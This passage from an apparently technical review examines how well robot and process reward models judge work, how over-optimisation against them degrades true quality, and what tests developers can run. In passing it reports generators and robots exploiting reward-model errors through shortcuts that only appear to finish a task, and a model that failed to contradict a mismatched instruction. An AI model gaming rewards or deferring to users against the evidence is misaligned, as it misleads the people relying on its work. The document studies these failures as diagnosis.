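Lee and colleagues also used the scores to train a WidowX arm by reinforcement learning on two tasks, putting a toy monkey on a yellow towel and opening a drawer. The reward came once, at the end of each attempt, from RoboReward 8B, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 or a person. The table gives the success rate in 20 trials after training.

| Source of reward | Monkey on towel | Drawer |
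|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward's rewards led to eight more successes than Gemini's on the first task and seven more on the second. These differences are large for 20 trials, though repeating the training might give different results.

Neither task was in RoboReward's training data, but the data did include 3,826 examples from the WidowX, the robot used in the trials. Few other robots supplied more. The trials therefore show that RoboReward can help a robot from its training data learn a new task, but not how well it would work with a robot it wasn't trained on.

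Gemini Robotics-ER was also a weak baseline. On the benchmark's WidowX videos, its error was 1.000, compared with 0.770 for RoboReward 8B and 0.530 for GPT-5 mini. The trials didn't include GPT-5 mini, so they can't show that a trained reward model was better for training this robot than the best general model of the time.

A person would easily notice Gemini's mistakes. It gave a score of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slid off to one side and the drawer stayed shut, and a 2 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave a 5 when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the videos in detail, it identified the objects correctly but got the decisive events wrong. For example, it described the fingers closing around the drawer handle and the robot placing the monkey on the towel. Gemini seems to have described what usually happens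 next instead of what the videos showed.

### The same model with and without training

RoboReward and commercial models differ in size and design as well as training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on material from 24 sources and compared each with the original model, using the same prompts. One copy decided which of two frames was closer to the goal, another estimated progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the third decided whether the task was complete.

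Training barely changed accuracy in judging completion, which rose from 69.2% to 69.4%. Kendall's tau for ordering frames rose from 0.26 to 0.30. The average error in progress fell from 0.378 to 0.302, the largest improvement of the three.

Even the trained model's progress estimates were poor by this measure. The labels were elapsed time at eleven evenly spaced points in each video. If all eleven were equally common in the test, a model that always output 0.5 would have an average error of only 0.27. That model would be useless as a reward, so average error can reveal little about how well a model would work as one. In simulation, the trained model's estimates correlated clearly with the simulator's measure of progress.

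Wu and colleagues then used the progress scores to improve policies on real robots. For each of four tasks, they recorded 60 attempts, had the trained and untrained models score them, and retrained the policy with more copies of the good attempts and none of the bad ones. The table gives the number of successes in 60 trials.

| Task | Original policy | Scores from untrained Qwen3-VL | Scores from trained model |
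|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Can onto cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Tissue out of box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

The trained model's scores improved the policy on all four tasks. The untrained model's scores worked slightly better on the tissue task but made the policy worse on two others, and success at opening the drawer fell by more than half. A developer using the untrained model would have had to test each new policy to find out whether the scores had helped.

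The results were closer in simulation, where the original policy succeeded 55.6% of the time. Training with the simulator's reward, which uses the true state of the scene, raised this to only 60.7%, so there was little room for the reward models to differ. The trained progress model reached 58.9%. The untrained Qwen model reached 57.6% when asked whether the task was complete, but only 54.4% when asked to estimate progress. Robometer reached 57.4% and RoboReward 8B 53.4%.

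RoboReward's low result doesn't mean that its training was worthless, because it learned to score finished attempts and Wu and colleagues asked for a new reward every ten steps. The results suggest that a general model without reward training can be competitive if the developer asks it the right question. Qwen3-VL seems better at judging whether a task is complete than how far along it is.

### Changing the prompt

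The prompt can also make a good general model look bad. Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with GPT-5 mini because it was the best commercial model on RoboRewardBench. They prompted GPT-5 mini using GVL, which shows the model the frames in shuffled order and asks how complete the task is in each one. The shuffling is meant to stop the model from giving later frames higher scores just because they come later.

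With this method, GPT-5 mini had a tau of 0.19 on the new recordings, against 0.64 for Robometer. Without ties, a tau of 0.19 would mean that GPT-5 mini ordered about 60% of pairs correctly. TOPReward had a tau of 0.13. It asks Qwen3-VL 8B, without further training, whether the robot completes the task, and uses the probability that the model answers "true" as the reward.

Liang and colleagues also tested failure detection on 100 attempts by a Franka arm at seven tasks, 70 of which failed. The average F1 score was 0.81 for Robometer, 0.74 for RoboReward-4B and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. A model that called most attempts failures scored 0 on five tasks, so this F1 seems to balance accuracy on failures with accuracy on successes, as in ProcessBench. When judging attempts to move a computer mouse, GPT-5 mini scored 0.89 and Robometer 0.91, but GPT-5 mini scored 0 on attempts to pull out a tissue.

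These results are stronger evidence against this way of prompting GPT-5 mini than against the model itself. Shuffling the frames removes evidence, since a frame of a gripper holding a cup just above a table could come from picking the cup up or putting it down. The failure test also relied on inconsistencies in the scores from frame to frame, which a model scoring shuffled frames may produce even for a smooth success. GPT-5 mini came close to the best trained model on RoboRewardBench, where it saw whole videos in order and gave each a single score.

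Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, think the main problem with prompting is that models assume the robot has succeeded. They asked GPT-5.3 to reward each moment of a video of a robot folding a shirt, but described the task as "unfolding the shirt". GPT-5.3 didn't point out the mismatch and wrote a program that rewarded any change in the pixels between frames, so the robot would have earned rewards just for moving. Memmel and colleagues attribute this to training on human feedback, which can make models less likely to contradict a user.

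Their remedy is to hide the instruction while the model watches the video. D&A, short for "describe and assess", works in three steps:

- The model sees the video and the instruction, and lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
- In a separate call, it sees about eight frames and the list, but not the instruction, and describes what the robot does.
- In another call, it reads the description and the instruction without seeing the video. It writes down what the finished task would look like, then scores each frame from 0 to 1 against that.

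For the shirt video, the second call should describe folding, and the third should distinguish a folded shirt from an unfolded one. Writing down the goal first also helps the model score partial progress. Without that step, the model often scored every frame 0 or simply raised the score steadily from 0 to 1.

The method depends on an accurate description, because the call that assigns the scores can't check the description against the video. When Lee and colleagues asked Gemini Robotics-ER only for a description, it described a grasp that hadn't happened, so hiding the instruction doesn't prevent every false success. The model also has to perceive the video well enough to detect, for example, that the fingers missed the handle.

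The wording of the instruction may also affect the reward. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards*, a 2026 paper that introduces the benchmark RoboRMBench, reports that vision-language reward models can give the same video contradictory rewards when someone rephrases the task. A developer can check for this by scoring a few videos with several versions of the instruction.

### Results with newer models

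General models didn't steadily improve at judging robots during 2025. On RoboRewardBench, GPT-5 had an error of 0.811, while the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had errors of 0.901 and 0.887. At that point, there seemed to be little reason to wait for the next general model.

It looks stronger with the models of 2026. Memmel and colleagues tested D&A on RoboRewardBench, on Liang and colleagues' recordings and on a benchmark of their own. Gemini 3 Flash had ranked only 12th on RoboRewardBench with an ordinary prompt, but with D&A it performed about as well as Robometer and RoboReward. With GPT-6 Astra, D&A came first on all three benchmarks. Across 28 models from four families, D&A generally worked better with more capable models.

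The trained models that GPT-6 Astra beat have only 4 or 8 billion parameters, so this isn't evidence that training has stopped helping. GPT-6 Astra might also improve if it were fine-tuned on a million robot videos, but nobody outside OpenAI can do that. Among the models developers can choose from now, a small trained model is no longer the most accurate on these tests.

Newer general models may have trained on RoboRewardBench, since Lee and colleagues published its videos and labels in January 2026. That can't easily explain the result on a new benchmark, but Memmel and colleagues built that benchmark themselves. At least four of them also worked on Robometer, though, so they had little reason to underrate it.

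They also trained real robots with D&A's rewards, on one task with a Franka arm and two with a pair of YAM arms. They report improvements in success rate of 95%, 15% and 45% over the other reward models. In the Franka test, TOPReward gave high rewards for picking up either a banana or an ice cream cone, although only one was the right object. On the YAM tasks, Robometer gave similar rewards to efficient and clumsy movements.

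Other evidence is more mixed. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best evaluators' final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select training data. Scores given during an attempt were less reliable because they tracked the robot's progress through its movements more closely than the state of the task.

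In that study, RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress. This may be because its shortened training videos show the robot leaving work unfinished but never undoing it. Robometer's reversed videos do show work being undone.

None of the 27 evaluators indicated that the camera had missed the decisive moment. RoboReward could hardly have learned to, because its scale has no score for "can't tell" and GPT-5 mini was instructed to reject examples whose important details weren't visible. If a gripper hides the carrot from the camera, the developer will still get a score, with no sign that it's a guess.

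If two models are similarly accurate, speed may decide which one to use. On a workstation graphics card, Wu and colleagues' trained model took 0.36 seconds to estimate progress, while the version that first wrote out a comparison of two frames took about seven seconds. D&A needs several written answers from a larger model. It also needs the whole video, so it can score only finished attempts. That is fast enough for sorting recordings or rewarding finished attempts, but a robot that has to stop as soon as it succeeds, as in Liang and colleagues' trials with Robometer, needs a model that can judge from the frames so far.

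## Whether test scores predict usefulness in selection, search and training

Most of the results so far come from scoring a fixed set of answers or recordings. When a developer uses the scores, that set changes. Best-of-N keeps the answers that the reward model rates highest, and training makes such answers more common. Both therefore favor answers that the reward model overrates, even if the subject and the generator stay the same. As a result, a reward model can do well on a fixed test and still fail when used for selection or training.

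### How selection finds a reward model's mistakes

Suppose the true quality of a generator's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score $s$ is the true quality $X$ plus an independent random error $Z$ with the same distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the expected quality of an answer with a known score, which in this case becomes

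$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

Quality and error have equal variance here, so on average half of any high score is error. The highest-scoring of four answers has an average score of 1.5 and an average quality of 0.7. With 256 answers, those averages are 4.0 and 2.0. The gap between score and quality widens, but quality keeps rising, so this kind of noise inflates the scores of the selected answers without making selection harmful.

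Errors concentrated in a few answers are more dangerous. Imagine a second generator whose answers are right 50% of the time. Another 49% are wrong and get low scores, and the last 1% are wrong but have some feature that earns them the highest score of all. Best-of-N then succeeds only if the sample contains a right answer and none of the overrated ones, which has a probability of $0.99^N - 0.49^N$:

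| Number of answers | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing a right one | 50% | 90% | 85% | 53% | 8% |

Given one right and one wrong answer, this reward model would pick the right one 98% of the time, because it scores only one wrong answer in 50 above the right one. The noisy reward model in the first example orders only 75% of pairs correctly, yet it still improves selection from 256 answers, while the more accurate model makes it much worse. Weighted majority voting would mostly avoid the problem, because the wrong answers with high scores are only 1% of the total, too few to outvote the right ones.

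### How true quality rises and falls

To avoid paying people to judge every answer, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured over-optimisation using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a generator against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score as the true reward.

They measured how far optimisation had gone by the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original, which is zero if both give every text the same probability. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ and the true reward starting at zero, the results followed two formulas:

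$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early benefit, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors erode it. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-N and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, the KL divergence, $d^2$, is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so a peak at $d = 2$ is reached with about 150 answers. According to the formula, the whole gain would be gone at $d = 4$, which would take about 24 million answers. Reinforcement learning has no such limit because each update starts from the previous one, so a developer can train well past the peak while the reward model's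 score is still rising. Adding a penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

However, training with reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true reward than best-of-N selection did. It also covered far more distance for the same improvement, so the two methods' values of $d$ aren't comparable.

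Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimisation moves the generator's work away from the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the generator may keep lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping. Over-optimisation is then a generator shift that the developer causes. In a new subject, the reward model is outside its training data from the start, so $\beta$ should be larger and the peak should come earlier, but this experiment didn't include a change of subject.

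*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports the general pattern, finding that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a generator directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A quadratic in $d$ fits about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, to examine how much optimisation a given amount of training data can support. The highest true reward grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For their smallest model, this formula fitted only slightly better than $\log M$ ($R^2$ of 0.992 against 0.990), but both imply steeply diminishing returns. If the peak were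 exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

Their theory limits the gain over the original generator to

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A small $p$ means that comparisons made for one prompt say little about others. Optimising beyond $K = \log(1 + 2pM)$ can't raise the limit. With 300,000 comparisons and a $p$ of 0.01, that point corresponds to best-of-N with about 16,000 answers. With a $p$ of 0.00001, it corresponds to about 18.

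These aren't practical limits, because the theory treats the quality of each response as independent, whereas a real reward model learns about a response from similar ones. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-N and an idealised substitute for reinforcement learning. Still, the theory suggests that a large reward dataset from the wrong subject may allow very little selection.

### What best-of-N tests miss

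Researchers usually test PRMs by best-of-N, which checks only final answers. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen, who labelled 860,000 solutions both by sampling continuations and with a judge, compared best-of-N with ProcessBench, which tests whether a PRM can find the first error in a solution. The table gives average accuracy in choosing among eight solutions on seven mathematics and science test sets, and the ProcessBench score.

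| Scorer | Best of eight | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 66.2 | – |
| PRM, 7B, labels from sampled continuations | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| PRM, 7B, labels from a judge | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| PRM, 7B, labels from people | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen's ORM, 72B | 68.9 | 38.9 |
| Qwen's PRM, 72B | 69.3 | 78.3 |

The two tests rank the three small PRMs in opposite orders. Their best-of-eight results are only a point apart, so their order on that test could be due to chance. The two large models are better evidence because they are almost equally good at choosing answers but almost 40 points apart at finding errors.

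Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that generators often reach right answers by faulty steps, especially on hard problems. Best-of-N counts such a solution as a success, so a PRM that overlooks the fault loses nothing, while one that notices it may reject a right answer. ProcessBench contains 521 of these solutions. The PRM from *Math-Shepherd* located the error in 14% of them, the small PRM with human labels in 33% and Qwen's own 7-billion-parameter PRM in 56%. (Zhang and colleagues report different averages because they give the seven solutions from GSM8K as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH.)

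This tolerance does little harm when only the final answer matters, but it does in training.

Some PRMs may have become more like ORMs. For four of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the last step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, so the final answer often determined which solution was chosen. They attribute this to developers tuning PRMs on best-of-N alone. Some of those low scores were probably correct, because the last step of a faulty solution usually states a wrong answer.

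Testing only on easy problems can also lead a developer to choose training labels that generalise poorly. On GSM8K's school problems, the PRM trained on sampled continuations was the best at finding errors, scoring 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for a judge's labels. But it scored only 19.8 on Omni-MATH's Olympiad-level problems, where human labels gave 44.3 and a judge's labels gave 36.1.

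How well a PRM selects answers also depends on the rule for combining its step scores. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, PRMs trained on sampled continuations selected best when only the last step's score was used, while the others did better with the product or the minimum of the step scores. A PRM may therefore do poorly in a new subject because its scores were combined with the wrong rule.

### Worse choices from more candidates

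*Rewarding the Scientific Process* shows a clear case of over-optimisation in a new domain. It compares its own reward model, DataPRM, with mathematics PRMs on DABStep, a set of data analysis tasks, using a large Qwen model as the generator. DataPRM has 4 billion parameters and was trained on about 7,000 examples of data analysis. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Scorer | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
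|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 34.7 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 29.6 | 26.9 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 30.2 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| GenPRM, 32B | 32.7 | 33.1 | 34.2 |
| DataPRM, 4B | 37.1 | 39.8 | 40.9 |

The small mathematics PRM did steadily worse as it had more attempts to choose from. The percentages fit a set of 450 tasks, so it solved about 25 fewer with 16 attempts than with four. Majority voting over the same attempts improved, so the extra attempts were useful and the PRM chose badly among them.

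The paper identifies two kinds of mistake that mathematics PRMs make. They miss silent errors, where the code runs normally but produces a wrong result. In one example, an AI system reported that it had drawn a risk zone on a map, but the zone wasn't there. The PRMs also penalize useful exploration. A system may guess the name of a column in a data file, get an error message and then look up the right name. The PRMs often treat the wrong guess as fatal. DataPRM can run its own code to check a result, and it gives half marks for a correctable error.

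Results with few candidates don't always hold with many. One way of filtering DataPRM's training data raised accuracy from 37.1% to 38.0% with four candidates but lowered it from 40.9% to 39.3% with 16. These differences amount to only about four and seven tasks, so they may be due to chance, but they are a reason to test with as many candidates as the developer plans to use.

In beam search, the 72-billion-parameter mathematics PRM fell from 33.6% to 30.9% and then rose to 32.4% as the search grew, while DataPRM rose from 35.3% to 38.9%. The paper attributes the mathematics PRM's drop to search exploiting its errors. Because the drop partly reversed, it is weaker evidence of this than the small PRM's steady decline. Zhou and colleagues also found that judges' good results on finished answers didn't guarantee good results in search, where they had to score unfinished solutions.

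### Whether accuracy predicts what a model teaches

The best direct evidence that offline accuracy predicts success in training comes from a simulation in *RoboReward*. Lee and colleagues took versions of one Qwen2.5-VL reward model saved at different stages of its training, along with the untrained original. They measured each version's average error on held-out recordings, then used each version to train robot policies on three simulated tasks. Accuracy correlated with the resulting policy's performance at 0.83, so it accounted for about 69% of the variation in performance. Gao and colleagues had found weaker evidence of the same kind. Reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons seemed to do about equally well at choosing among 1,000 answers, whether their accuracy came from more parameters or more data.

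In both cases, the held-out data came from the same source as the training data, so neither result shows that accuracy in one domain predicts usefulness in another. Successive versions of one model also probably improve in most respects at once, whereas unrelated models can have the same average error but make different mistakes. The real-robot trials in *RoboReward* also favoured the more accurate model, but they compared only two models.

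The kind of reward also mattered in Lee and colleagues' simulation. Training with a reward model that had learned to predict only success or failure worked much worse than training with one that had learned to score progress. Training with the simulator's own success-or-failure signal worked well, so the weakness came from learning to predict that signal.

Robot reward models also tend to score bad behaviour too highly. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, analysed three leading models and found that all of them gave too much reward to behaviour that people would mark down, including unsafe interactions, poor execution and shortcuts that only appeared to complete the task. They blame the shortage of recorded failures, and report that adding even a modest amount of real bad behaviour to the training data reduced false successes.

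Average error doesn't show this bias because it counts overrating and underrating equally, even though they affect training differently. A robot that gets too little reward for a good grasp learns more slowly, but one that gets too much for a shortcut repeats it and collects more undeserved reward. Two reward models with the same average error could therefore produce robots that behave very differently.

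A useful teacher must also separate attempts at the same task. The paper on DataPRM trains its generator with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of attempts and gives attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If all the rewards in a group are equal, the generator learns nothing from the group. The last of four attempts has an advantage of 1.73 whether the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1 or 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, so a meaningless difference counts as much as a real one. As with judges, accuracy pooled across many tasks can hide poor ranking of the attempts at each task.

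DataPRM supplied the step rewards that, combined with outcome rewards, beat outcome rewards alone in training for data analysis. The combination also raised the share of tasks that the generator solved at least once in three attempts, while outcome rewards alone did not. Each attempt's reward was

$$r = 0.5\, r_{\text{outcome}} + 0.5 \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is DataPRM's score for step $t$. If its score for the last step disagreed with the true outcome, the outcome replaced it. With an outcome of 0 or 1, a wrong attempt therefore always gets less than 0.5 and a right one always gets more. DataPRM's scores could affect the order only among attempts with the same outcome, so a wrong attempt that it overrated could never outrank a right one. But if every attempt in a group was wrong, training would still reinforce the one that DataPRM rated highest.

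Even this partial safeguard requires the correct answer to every training task. The experiment shows that a PRM can add to known outcomes, but not that it can replace them where no answer key exists. The paper also used only one PRM for training, so its results can't show whether the PRMs that performed best in selection would also have worked best in training.

### Tests to run before each use

Any test in a new domain needs some examples with trusted labels, from an answer key or experts. These examples should come from the generator or robot that the developer will use. It also helps to check the highest-scoring examples. In the invented example with 1% overrated answers, a random sample of 100 would contain about one overrated answer. If the developer scored 10,000 answers and read the top 50, all 50 would be overrated.

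For selection, the developer should compare the reward model with majority voting on the same sampled answers, at the planned number of candidates and at several times that number. If accuracy peaks and then falls as candidates are added, using fewer candidates or weighted voting would be safer. Different ways of combining step scores are also worth trying, but on separate questions so that the final comparison stays fair.

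Such a comparison needs many questions to detect a small gain. If exactly one of the two methods is right on a share $c$ of the $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about $\sqrt{c/n}$. With 200 questions and a $c$ of 10%, that is 2.2 percentage points, so a gain of less than about four and a half points could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions and the same $c$, the developer could detect a gain of about two points.

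A reward model meant to guide search should be tested on partial solutions. The developer can stop solutions partway, sample several next steps from the same point and continue each one many times. The reward model should give higher scores to the steps that lead to correct answers more often. Some of the solutions should contain mistakes that the generator later corrects, because a search that discards such solutions may lose its best candidates. The last check is to compare the full search with best-of-N using the same amount of compute, since search can improve on a single answer and still do no better than best-of-N.

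Before training, the developer should deliberately collect bad work, including failures, shortcuts and unsafe behaviour, and count how often it outscores acceptable work on the same task. For robots, Liu and colleagues also check whether a subtask earns similar credit when the robot does the subtasks in a different valid order. Even models that otherwise estimated progress well gave inconsistent credit across orders, which could teach a robot to prefer one order for no reason.

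Passing these tests isn't enough, because training will produce work that none of them contained. The developer should start with a short run and have experts regularly judge a random sample of the new work without seeing the reward model's scores. If those scores rise but the experts' ratings don't, the developer should stop training, return to an earlier version of the generator and retrain the reward model on the work the experts rated.

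Gao and colleagues estimate that such retraining increases the true reward by $\beta d \log k$ if the developer covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round. Four rounds instead of one would add about $1.4\beta d$. The benefit grows with $\beta$, which may well be large in an unfamiliar domain, so the budget for expert labels should cover the training run as well as the tests before it.
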